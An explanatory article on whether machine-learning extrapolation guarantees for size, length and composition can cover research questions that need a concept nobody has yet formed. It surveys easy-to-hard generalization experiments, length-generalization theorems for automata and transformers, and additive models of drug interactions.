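# Conceptual novelty and the limits of extrapolation guarantees

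## What is claimed about conceptual novelty?

Conceptual novelty is a proposed kind of difficulty in research. A question is conceptually novel if answering it requires a concept that nobody has formed yet, however short or simple the answer looks afterwards. The idea matters in machine learning because researchers want to train systems on problems with known answers and then use them on problems whose answers are unknown. Mathematicians can prove that a system stays correct for some ways of moving from the first kind of problem to the second. According to one argument, no such proof can cover a question that needs a missing concept.

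A program that has learned to add numbers of up to five digits might be given two fifty-digit numbers. The sum is longer than any it has seen, but it uses the same ten digits and the same rule for carrying. A different kind of task would be to ask a physicist in 1900 whether two distant events happened at the same time. The question is short and uses ordinary words. But Einstein (1905) defines simultaneity in its first section, and in its theory observers in relative motion can give different answers and all be right. Henri Poincaré raised this possibility only in 1900, and a physicist who had not come across it would have looked for the one true answer.

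Programs often fail at the long sums too. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), the best networks trained on sums of up to five digits scored 98.3% on fifteen-digit sums but 21.3% on twenty-digit ones. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists a method that went from six digits to fifty with 100% accuracy, while all six architectures in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) were perfect on one to eight digits and lost accuracy beyond that. Still, everybody agrees on what success would be, and a single short procedure achieves it. *ALTA* (2024) describes an addition program for a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that works at any length, even when reduced to the parts needed for examples of up to three digits. Nobody could have written the corresponding procedure for the 1900 question without first changing what "at the same time" meant.

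### The terms

A supervised learner receives examples, which pair an input with a label, the answer that someone has vouched for. The inputs come from a training distribution, which sets how probable each input is. The support of that distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For the program that practises on numbers of up to five digits, the support includes every pair of such numbers but no pair of fifty-digit numbers. The learner uses the examples to choose one function from a hypothesis class, the set of functions or theories available to it.

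More data helps in a well-understood way inside the support of the training distribution, but data alone can't determine which function a learner should choose outside it. Suppose the training examples only include numbers of up to five digits. A function that adds correctly everywhere and one that returns zero for anything longer than five digits agree on every example the learner could see, so whatever makes it choose the right one has to come from the hypothesis class or from the learner's preferences within it. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about hard reasoning problems, arguing that however large the training set is, somebody can pose a problem whose solution is more complex than any in it.

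A test input can fall outside the training support in several standard ways, such as being longer than the training inputs or combining familiar components in an unfamiliar way. Samiei and colleagues add the case where the shortest solution takes more steps than any solution seen in training. A short input can need more steps than a long one. For example, a two-line logic puzzle may need a deep chain of inference, while a long row of repeated letters is trivial to process. All of these are structural extrapolation, which means going beyond the training range along an axis chosen before training starts. We can say how far along that axis a given test problem lies. An extrapolation guarantee is a theorem that states conditions under which a learner that is right on its training range is also right beyond it.

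Easy-to-hard generalization means performing well on hard problems after training only on easy ones with reliable labels. It is a looser notion because "hard" does not specify the dimension along which the problems differ. A problem can be hard because it is long, because it requires specialist knowledge, or for reasons nobody has identified.

### Why people want it

Correct labels are harder to get for more difficult problems. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) cite specialised physics problems on which people who have doctorates, or are studying for them, can err as much as 40% of the time. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) adds that expert labels in medicine and law are expensive. If a problem is unsolved, no expert can supply the labels,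 however much money is available.

Worse, people may confidently supply wrong labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses plans to have AI systems do the research that would make later AI systems safe. Much of that research consists of judgements that humans get systematically wrong. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. A learner trained on those physicists' labels would have learned their mistake too. The natural response is therefore to train on tasks that people can judge and trust the result to carry over to tasks they can't.

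Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task that nobody can evaluate. People must either find a way to evaluate the task or understand generalization well enough to predict it without measuring it. A theorem would be the best form of that understanding, so it matters a lot which problems the theorems cover.

### What the experiments found

Hase and colleagues ran the best-known early test. They took four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires chaining facts together, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by seven measures of hardness, as far as each dataset allowed:

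- the school grade of the question
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
- the cognitive skill it demands, from remembering up to evaluating
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- a model-based measure, computed from how much probability smaller models give the right answer as they train on more data

These measures correlated only weakly with one another, although models did worse on harder questions by every one of them.

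The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, an open language model from Meta, with checks on smaller versions and on two other model families. The researchers put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt, or else fitted a small classifier or a small set of extra weights on 160 examples. They then tested on hard questions only and calculated the share of the supervision gap that easy examples recovered:

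(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, no examples and hard examples, respectively. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, it has recovered 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Easy examples could produce higher accuracy than hard ones if their labels were cleaner, for instance when a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard ones were wrong. The recovered share fell as the difference in difficulty between examples and questions grew. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

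Later work gives the general claim less support. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) based difficulty on model performance instead of human measures. They gathered the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). They divided each dataset into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were concentrated in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than with no fine-tuning. Human measures of difficulty barely tracked difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with it at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and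 at −0.08 on another. The "hard" sets in earlier experiments therefore probably held many questions that were easy for the models. The results may also differ from earlier ones partly because Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which leaves less for easy examples to bring out.

Results from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, are mixed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five levels beat the others at every level. But in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised the score on hard tasks by 60.1 points. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of 3.5% to 12.1% in mathematical reasoning with labels on only a small share of easy problems. These results may be compatible, because easy and hard tasks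 in the same shop follow the same rules, and a model that has learned those rules has learned most of what the hard tasks need. Consistent with this explanation, *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) reports that gains shrank as test problems became less similar to the training problems, and that the choice of training method made little difference on the least similar ones. Another approach, used in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, is to train an evaluator on easier problems and have it score attempts at harder ones.

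Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions that break unsupervised elicitation methods, and no technique they tried was reliable. Most lost over ten percentage points on arithmetic when the prompt showed a character agreeing with one of the solutions. When the researchers mixed political value statements with the arithmetic, the methods were about as confident on the value statements, which have no factual answer, as on the sums. The 1900 question about simultaneity also had no answer as posed, though political values are at best a loose analogy for a defect in physics.

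None of these experiments tests conceptual novelty. One of the college questions in the study by Hase and colleagues asks how few time units a computer with unlimited processors needs to run six assignment statements. A third-grader cannot answer that, but textbooks cover parallel execution, so a model trained on them has already been exposed to it. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, the earlier stage of training on a huge body of text. They do not conclude that easy examples teach "entirely new skills", and they warn that the finding may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. This limit is hard to avoid because a test needs an answer key, and whoever wrote the key already had the concepts. Those concepts are very likely in the model's training text too, unless that text stops before they appeared.

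### The argument

The four lines below give the case for a separate kind of difficulty. Here, a "vocabulary" is the set of basic concepts that a person, theory or program can use to state problems and answers.

1. Every extrapolation guarantee holds only along axes fixed in advance, such as size, length or new combinations of known parts.
2. Some research questions need a concept that is missing from the present vocabulary.
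3. Supplying a missing concept is not movement along any of those axes.
4. So no extrapolation guarantee covers those questions.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it is modest. A learner without a guarantee may still succeed, as the networks that added fifteen-digit numbers mostly did. However, there is no assurance that it will, and on an unsolved question there is no known answer to check its output against.

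The claim about axes concerns a body of theorems, and one counterexample would refute it. The claim that some questions need missing concepts rests on history. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that special relativity required physicists to abandon the concepts available in 1905, and that recombining them would not have been enough. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, make the same distinction more generally, between searching within a frame and changing the frame. Their examples include negative numbers and entropy. A conceptual leap is a step to an answer that uses a concept missing from the previous vocabulary, and it is disputed whether anyone has ever made one.

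Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Cao and Yang offer a definition that ought to support it. They call a basic concept a primitive, and they measure a solution by its description length, the number of symbols it takes to write down in a given language. Fix a family of tasks and a search budget, meaning a limit on how much searching the learner may do. Adding a primitive π to the language counts as a real extension if it meets two conditions. Some tasks with no solution findable within the budget must become solvable. And the primitive must pay for itself across the family:

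L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

Here L(π) is the length of π in the old language, and L(f) and L′(f) are the lengths of the shortest findable solutions to task f before and after the addition. (A task with no findable solution counts as infinitely long, so the inequality only has bite among tasks that were solvable already.)

The definition supports the third premise less than it seems to. It counts the resources needed to write π out in the old language, which assumes that the old language can express π, and the newly solvable tasks were out of reach only for a searcher with that resource limit. Cao and Yang have defined a concept that takes too many resources to find. If a missing concept is only that, supplying one looks like movement along the axis of solution complexity that Samiei and colleagues describe. Cao and Yang also concede that machines already supply concepts in a bounded way. DreamCoder,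 a program-writing system, saves recurring fragments of its solutions as library functions and uses them to build later programs, although people choose its tasks and supply the test of success.

Such doubts lead to three replies to the argument. The first is that a new concept is only a long combination of old ones, so finding it just takes more search. The second is that people and machines reach new concepts by small steps, each close to what they already have. The third is that models already supply whatever concepts research needs. Its defenders can point to May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that, according to Jeannot, nobody had thought to apply there.

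## What do guarantees about size, length and composition promise?

A good place to start is a bound from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a function learned on one kind of data over to another kind. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It covers yes-or-no questions. For every function h in the hypothesis class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

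S, the source, is the distribution of training inputs. T, the target, is the distribution of inputs on which people will use the function. The left side is h's error rate on the target, and the terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), h's error rate on the source, which anyone with labelled training data can estimate.
- ½ d(S, T), the divergence between the two domains. Take any two functions in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence term is the largest gap that any pair in H produces. Estimating it takes inputs from both domains but no labels.
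- λ, the error of the best single hypothesis for both domains, which is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) for any h* in H. Estimating it takes target labels, and those are usually what people lack.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

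Long addition shows how weak the bound can be. Suppose each input is two numbers and a proposed sum, and the yes-or-no question is whether the sum is right. Numbers in the source have up to five digits, and numbers in the target have fifty. Suppose also that H contains a correct checker and a function that matches it up to five digits but gives the opposite answer on anything longer. The two functions agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the divergence term is 1. The bound then allows a target error of up to 100%, even though the source error and λ can both be zero.

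The bound is useful if any two functions in H disagree about as often on long sums as on short ones. A missing concept might produce a large λ, if no function in H could express the answer. The theorems about size, length and composition all give stronger guarantees than this bound by restricting H, or the learner's choice within it, so that agreement on the training range guarantees agreement beyond it.

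### Size

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) began with feedforward networks, which have no structure suited to a particular task. The networks used ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The main result is that outside the training range, such a network's output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

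The proof covers an idealised case, a two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Ordinary networks behaved similarly in the experiments. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training range accounted for over 99% of the variation.

This rules out most curved functions. Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. If it continues along the tangent at 1, it will predict 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. In the experiments the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

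ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the network converges to the true linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. The condition is stricter than the one for linear regression because a ReLU network can also fit functions that aren't straight lines. If all the training values of x are positive, for example, both x and |x| fit the data. The researchers found much larger errors when they restricted some input dimensions to one sign or held one dimension constant.

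How, then, do some networks handle graphs much larger than any they trained on? (A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges.) Graph neural networks repeatedly update each node's value using the values of its neighbours, and some of them find shortest paths well outside the training range. The explanation that Xu and colleagues offer starts from the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by repeating one step:

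d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u) ]

Here d_k(u) is the shortest distance from the starting node to u in at most k steps, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. The only nonlinear operation is taking the minimum. If the designers build the minimum into the network, the trainable part only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear function that ReLU networks can extrapolate. If the network sums over neighbours, as is more common, the trainable part has to learn something nonlinear and will probably fail outside its training range.

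Experiments on shortest paths supported this, although very sparse and very dense training graphs increased the errors. The theorem covers a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, with a network that takes a maximum. It also requires variety in the training graphs. Training only on cycles breaks this condition because every node in a cycle has exactly two edges. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) reports that Nerem and colleagues (2025) later showed that trained graph networks can learn a Bellman-Ford procedure that works for shortest paths of any length.

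One more experiment by Xu and colleagues is especially relevant to conceptual novelty. They trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, the networks did badly on unseen masses and distances. The researchers then added a quantity to the edge between each pair of bodies u and v:

m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³

Here m is mass and x is position. Extrapolation improved, although anyone could calculate this quantity from the original inputs. Apart from a constant, it is Newton's inverse-square law. People who already knew the law had supplied the hard part, so the network only had to learn the nearly linear remainder. Xu and colleagues accept that finding the right nonlinear operation often takes expertise or a search over many models. They also think pretraining on unlabelled data can supply useful operations, so people may not always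 have to write them in.

### Length

A much broader and older guarantee comes from E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied when a learner can identify a language from examples. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates his result for inputs of growing length. The true rule assigns yes or no to every finite string of symbols, and it belongs to a class of rules that a computer can list one after another. The learner receives correct labels for all strings up to length N and returns the first rule on the list that fits them.

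As N grows, this learner eventually settles on the right rule and keeps it. Only finitely many rules come before the right one on the list, and each wrong rule among them mislabels at least one string. Once N reaches the length of the longest string needed to rule them all out, the right rule is the first one left. Gold called this identification in the limit.

The class could be every rule that a finite-precision transformer can compute, with or without written-out reasoning, and it may well include rules whose concepts nobody has formed. It can't be all computable rules, because no computer can list all and only the programs that always finish with an answer. The main weakness is that there may never be a way to tell that the learner has found the correct rule, since a rule that fits every string up to length 1,000 might still fail at length 1,001.

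If the list runs from simple rules to complex ones, the learner picks the simplest consistent program. Chen and colleagues call this learner the minimum-complexity interpolator and ask how long its training strings must be. Any two different rules of complexity up to c have a shortest string on which they disagree, and the length complexity is the length of the longest such string over all pairs. The simplest consistent program is always correct when the training strings reach this length. If they were shorter, some two rules would both fit the data and no learner could tell which was right, so no learner can do better in the worst case.

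For finite automata the answer is a simple formula. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to a fixed table, and answers yes if it finishes in an accepting state. The theorem, with its conditions, is as follows:

- Some automaton with at most c states gives the correct answer for every string of zeros and ones.
- The learner receives the correct answer for every string of length at most N, where N is at least 2c − 2.
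- The learner returns an automaton with the fewest states that fits all those answers.
- Then the returned automaton gives the correct answer for every string of every length.

An automaton with two states can follow the rule "the string has an odd number of 1s", so c = 2 and strings of up to two symbols are enough. There are seven of these, counting the empty string. The learner needs a rejecting state to start in and an accepting state to reach after a 1. The labels for 00, 01, 10 and 11 then determine the transition table. So seven correct labels determine the answer even for a string of a million symbols. Strings of up to one symbol would not be enough, because the rule "contains at least one 1" fits them equally well.

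The guarantee depends heavily on the limit on the number of states. The rule "contains exactly one 1" gives the same answers on all seven strings but a different answer on 111. It needs three states, so the theorem excludes it only because we assume in advance that two are enough. The labels must also be correct and complete. Finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

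Using a guarantee of this kind requires computing the required length. Chen and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule. One direction follows because a computable length bound would let you compare two descriptions by testing both on every string up to the bound. Algorithms can decide whether two finite automata define the same rule, but they can't do so for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. Gold's guarantee still covers these grammars, so the simplest-grammar learner will eventually find a correct grammar, but nobody can compute in general how much data it will need.

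Transformers can have the same problem, depending on how they handle numbers. Much of the theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the symbols seen so far and compare the counts. For example, a one-layer C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's. Chen and colleagues found that, for one-layer programs whose constants are at most T, training strings of length proportional to T² are enough to guarantee generalization to longer strings. For a restricted set of two-layer programs, the required length is T raised to a power that grows with K, the number of comparisons in the first layer. They left open what happens without the restrictions.

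*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., March 2026) proves that unrestricted C-RASP has no computable length bound, even with two layers. The proof turns any equation in whole numbers, such as x² + y² = z², into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

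Multiplication is the difficult part. A string represents 2 × 3 = 6 with two x's followed by three blocks, each containing two z's and one y, for a total of three y's and six z's. The program has to check that every block has as many z's as there are x's. It can only compare running totals, so each block also contains marked copies of its symbols, which bring the difference between the totals back to zero before the next block starts. Similar programs handle addition and constants, and a longer string joins all the parts.

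No computable length bound exists, because it could be used to decide whether any given equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do. The test would compare the equation's program with a program that rejects everything, on all strings up to the bound. If the two agreed, the equation would have no solution. The result also holds for transformers whose numerical precision inside attention (the step in which the network weighs earlier symbols) grows with the logarithm of the input length.

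Yang and colleagues rule out an algorithm that takes a program size and returns a sufficient training length. Some finite length is still enough for each size, so their result doesn't show that transformers can't generalize to longer inputs. They suggest that trained transformers fail beyond a certain length partly because they need extremely long training strings. That could be right, but the theorem concerns the hardest programs of each size, and a particular task such as addition might need only a modest length.

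They also proved that a computable bound does exist for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. The bound is exponential in the size of the transformer, and in the worst case it can't be much better. For example, the threshold 2³⁰ takes only 31 bits to write in a program, but a learner that never sees a string with about a billion a's can't distinguish the rule "accept if there are at least 2³⁰ a's" from "never accept". Real computers have fixed precision, so this is arguably the more realistic case, though a bound of a billion symbols would have little practical use.

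The negative result covers a larger class of programs than the earlier bounds, so it doesn't contradict them. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues can't make comparisons that involve a constant, such as "at most four more a's than b's". Yang and colleagues show that such programs therefore can't recognise brackets nested to a limited depth. Izzo and colleagues also obtained bounds for two-layer transformers, but they assumed that small changes in a layer's input cause only proportionately small changes in its output, an assumption that C-RASP programs seem to violate.

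Izzo and colleagues give a proof that explains more intuitively why length generalization happens. For any long input, they construct a short one on which the transformer behaves nearly the same way. In the one-layer case with finite precision, the short input keeps roughly the same proportions of the symbols that attention selects. If a learned transformer and the true one agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on the long input too. The short inputs have to be longer when the weights are larger, the alphabet is bigger or the required accuracy is higher.

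All these bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to some length, which no real training set includes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) accounts for both the length of the training strings and their number. Its results apply to fixed-precision transformers that receive no explicit information about position, and they require that a transformer no larger than the learner can compute the true function. If two such transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings, because they can add to what they have recorded about a string but can't erase it. A comparison of the two therefore moves forward through a limited number of stages, and a string of length C is long enough to reach any of them.

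Suppose the learner fits N random strings of length up to K, and let s be the number of symbols in the alphabet. With high probability, its error on strings up to any greater length is at most

ρB / (N · a(K))

Here B depends mainly on the sizes of the two transformers, and ρ is s / (s − 1). The term a(K) is the probability of getting at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 20, a(K) is zero when K is 19, so no number of samples gives a guarantee. When K is 20, a(K) is about one in a million, so the bound requires about a million times as many samples as it would if a(K) were 1. When K is 40, a(K) is 0.56 and the factor is below two. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number of samples required by a factor of more than half a million.

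There is some sign of a threshold in experiments as well. Yang and colleagues cite work by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but training on 30 digits could carry over to 60. Larger models and more data made little difference. (A model might also extend its own range by training on its answers to slightly longer problems, as long as those answers are right.)

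Other theorems make weaker assumptions about the learner and stronger ones about the task. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the correct output depends on a small, fixed number of earlier symbols, however long the input is, and that the rest of the input is random background. An example is finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and returning the symbol that followed it. An idealised attention head then has low average error on longer inputs, provided that the relevant symbols also lie close together or that the designers label positions in a way that suits the task.

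Golowich and colleagues also show why a guarantee about average error needs an assumption about the test inputs. If the learned function is badly wrong on even one long string, its average error will be large on a test distribution that contains only that string. The alternative is to prove that the learner finds exactly the right function. Golowich and colleagues say that Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) did this, under suitable assumptions, for a model that resembles an attention head.

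These conditions can be very narrow. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) analyses a single attention head that uses only the positions of symbols. When the head encodes relative distance, it can learn to look one symbol back and will do so correctly at any length. It can't learn to copy, because the distance between a symbol and its copy grows with the input. The theory matched 2,625 measurements on trained models. The main theorem doesn't cover addition or sorting, because the right place to look in those tasks depends on the symbols themselves as well as their positions.

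### Composition

A learner can also meet familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination. Suppose that researchers test two drugs on cancer cells, and let x and y be 1 if the first and second drug are present and 0 if they are absent. The function f(x, y) is the percentage of cells that survive. The researchers have measured three of the four combinations:

| | Without drug 2 (y = 0) | With drug 2 (y = 1) |
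|---|---|---|
| Without drug 1 (x = 0) | 100 | 50 |
| With drug 1 (x = 1) | 60 | ? |

If f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) for some functions g and h, the missing corner follows from the others:

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 60 + 50 − 100 = 10

The sum at the fourth corner is 10 however the learner divides the total between g and h. For example, the learner could use g(0) = 100, g(1) = 60, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = −50, or it could add 7 to both values of g and subtract 7 from both values of h.

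The function could also include an interaction term, so that f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + cxy. The product xy is zero at all three measured corners, so the measurements are the same for every value of c, and repeating them would give no information about c, however many times it was done. At the fourth corner, f is 10 + c, so 30% of the cells survive if c is 20 and none survive if c is −10.

A prediction of 30 follows if each drug has the same proportional effect regardless of the other. The first drug leaves 60% of cells alive and the second leaves 50%, so together they leave 60% of 50%, or 30%. This is a product rule, f(x, y) = a(x)b(y), and it also determines the fourth corner from the other three. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) uses a more general version. It represents a test input as a training input plus a difference, turns each into a list of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry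 and adds the products. Under stated conditions, this predicts unseen pairings of familiar inputs and familiar differences. But the three drug measurements fit the sum and the product equally well, so choosing between predictions of 10 and 30 requires something beyond those measurements.

The additive case extends to larger tables. Two features with ten possible values each give 100 combinations. We can represent the training data as a graph with a node for each of the 20 values and an edge for each combination that appears in training. If the edges connect all the nodes, the learner can work out every missing combination by chaining together steps like the one above. Nineteen well-chosen combinations are enough to connect the nodes, and they determine the other 81.

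*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) credits this connected-graph condition to Dong and Ma and gives a sharper one for any number of features. It represents each combination as a list of zeros and ones marking which value each feature takes. An unseen combination is predictable if its list is a weighted sum of the lists seen in training, with weights that add up to 1. In the drug example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the same weighted sum of the measurements gives the prediction of 10.

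*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves a related result for features that can be continuous. The function is again a sum with one term per feature or group of features, and each term can have any shape. The distribution of each feature or group must stay about the same between training and testing, but the combinations can change a great deal. The features must also vary separately enough in training. If x and y were always equal in training, for example, the learner could move any amount from g to h without changing any training answer, and its predictions for unequal x and y would be arbitrary. Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as "stylized".

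Sums and products are special cases of a known rule for combining parts. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer et al., 2023) allows other rules, as long as the learner is given the rule that produced the data and only has to learn what each part contributes. The parts might be objects, and the rule might describe how they overlap in an image. Every value of each part has to appear somewhere in training, with enough variation to determine that part's contribution. The learner can then handle combinations it hasn't seen.

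Can a learner discover an interaction without seeing the parts together? The example with c suggests not, but it treated each measurement as a single number. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, found an exception that uses the random variation in the measurements. In its simplest form, their model is

Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise)

The noise is added before g is applied, whereas most statistical models add it afterwards. Suppose that g is the exponential function, β₁ and β₂ are both 1, and the noise is −1 or +1 with equal probability. With both inputs at zero, the responses are 0.37 and 2.72. With one input at 1, they are 1 and 7.39, so the gap between them grows from 2.35 to 6.39. If the noise came after g, the gap would stay the same. The change in the gap therefore gives information about how g curves, and someone who knows g can calculate that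 the average response is 11.4 when both inputs are 1. Adding the two inputs' separate effects would give 6.8.

The theorem covers several interactions at once, but only under strong assumptions. The noise must have no upper or lower limit, and increasing it must always move the response in the same direction. The functions must be smooth, and the interactions must be built from exponentials and polynomials, though not from polynomials alone. The noise must also enter different interactions in sufficiently different ways. Some such condition is necessary, because without it two models with different interactions can produce exactly the same training data. Under these assumptions, single-input experiments determine the response to every combination within the ranges tested.

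Šola and colleagues tried the method on two collections of drug experiments, training on single drugs and testing on combinations. On the first, which covered 38 cancer drugs, the mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a purely additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary one. On the second, with 101 drugs, the additive network was better, at 0.73 against 0.82. They also used results from changing one training setting at a time to predict how well neural networks would perform under combinations of settings. Their method had the lowest average error on seven of eight datasets and the highest on the eighth. The software doesn't enforce all the theorem's assumptions, so these results support the method but don't test the theorem. The better function class differed between the two drug collections, and the researchers needed data on combinations to find out which was better.

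### What each theorem fixes in advance

In the table, "components" means the parts or operations that the learner takes as given.

| Guarantee | Function class | Components | What training must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation (Ben-David and colleagues) | Any chosen class of yes-or-no functions; the bound is only useful if one of them does well on both domains | None | Labelled source inputs; unlabelled target inputs to estimate the divergence |
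| Linear extrapolation (Xu and colleagues) | Linear functions, learned by a very wide two-layer ReLU network | ReLU units | Inputs in every direction from the origin |
| Largest number of edges at a node (Xu and colleagues) | That one graph function | A network that takes the maximum | Graphs with varied largest and smallest numbers of edges |
| Identification in the limit (Gold) | Any class of rules that a computer can list | The language in which the list is written | Correct labels for all strings up to an unknown length |
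| Finite automata (Chen and colleagues) | Automata with at most c states | The symbols and the form of the machine | Correct labels for all strings up to length 2c − 2 |
| Fixed-precision transformers (Yang and colleagues) | Transformers of limited size that round everywhere | The architecture and the precision | All strings up to a length exponential in the size |
| Sample size and length (Henry and colleagues) | Functions that a fixed-precision transformer no larger than the learner can compute | The architecture, precision and alphabet | Enough random strings, some of length C or more |
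| Sparse dependence (Golowich and colleagues) | Idealised attention heads | A fixed number of relevant symbols and one rule for using them | Shorter inputs from the same kind of distribution |
| Additive tables (*Compositional Risk Minimization*) | Sums with one term per feature | The features and their possible values | Combinations whose weighted sum gives the new one |
| Additive functions of continuous features (Dong and Ma) | Sums with one term per feature or group of features | The features and their grouping | Nearly the same distribution of each feature or group, with enough separate variation |
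| Known combination rule (Wiedemer and colleagues) | Functions that combine parts by one given rule | The parts and the rule | Every value of each part, with enough variation |
| Interactions from single inputs (Šola and colleagues) | Sums plus interactions of a restricted form, with noise inside them | The input variables and the way noise enters | The full range of each input, varied alone, and the distribution of responses |

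## How does a new concept differ from a new combination of old ones?

There is no agreed way to tell a new concept from a new combination of old ones, but people have strong intuitions about particular cases. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, gave a pair of examples in the discussion under his post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023). Suppose somebody shows a language model two lists, one of things that are red and smaller than a microwave oven, and the other of things that are either bigger than that or not red. Benson-Tilsen guessed that the model could work out the rule and use it, for instance to sort a new item. This wouldn't impress him much, even if the category was new to the model.

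His other example was angular momentum, a measure of a system's rotation that stays constant unless something outside the system twists it. He proposed removing angular momentum and its mathematics from a model's training data but keeping what people have written about momentum and about rotation. Researchers would then show the model some examples, give it time to think and ask it about angular momentum, and he would be surprised if it answered correctly.

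The difference can't be that angular momentum has no definition in older terms. For a body moving in a plane, it is

L = x·p_y − y·p_x

where x and y give the body's position relative to some centre, and p_x and p_y are the two components of its momentum (mass times velocity). This combines familiar quantities, just as "red and smaller than a microwave" combines familiar properties. But it is far more useful. Take a planet of mass 1 that moves at speed 6 when it is closest to its sun, at distance 1, and at speed 2 when it is farthest away, at distance 3. Its speed, distance and momentum have all changed, but the size of L is 6 both times. The same quantity explains why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. Nothing comparable follows from knowing that an object is red and smaller than a microwave.

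Benson-Tilsen later had doubts about the test. Nick Tarleton, in a comment collected in *All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies*, expected a near-future reasoning model to pass a version of it. He thought that a model given several problems involving angular momentum would notice that the same product of position and momentum kept appearing. Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him very much, and that his example was underspecified. The modern formula uses the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors, but people had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone made the cross product explicit, so it is unclear whether the researchers should delete the cross product too. He concluded that most concepts are large and have long histories, which makes it hard to say what removing one would involve.

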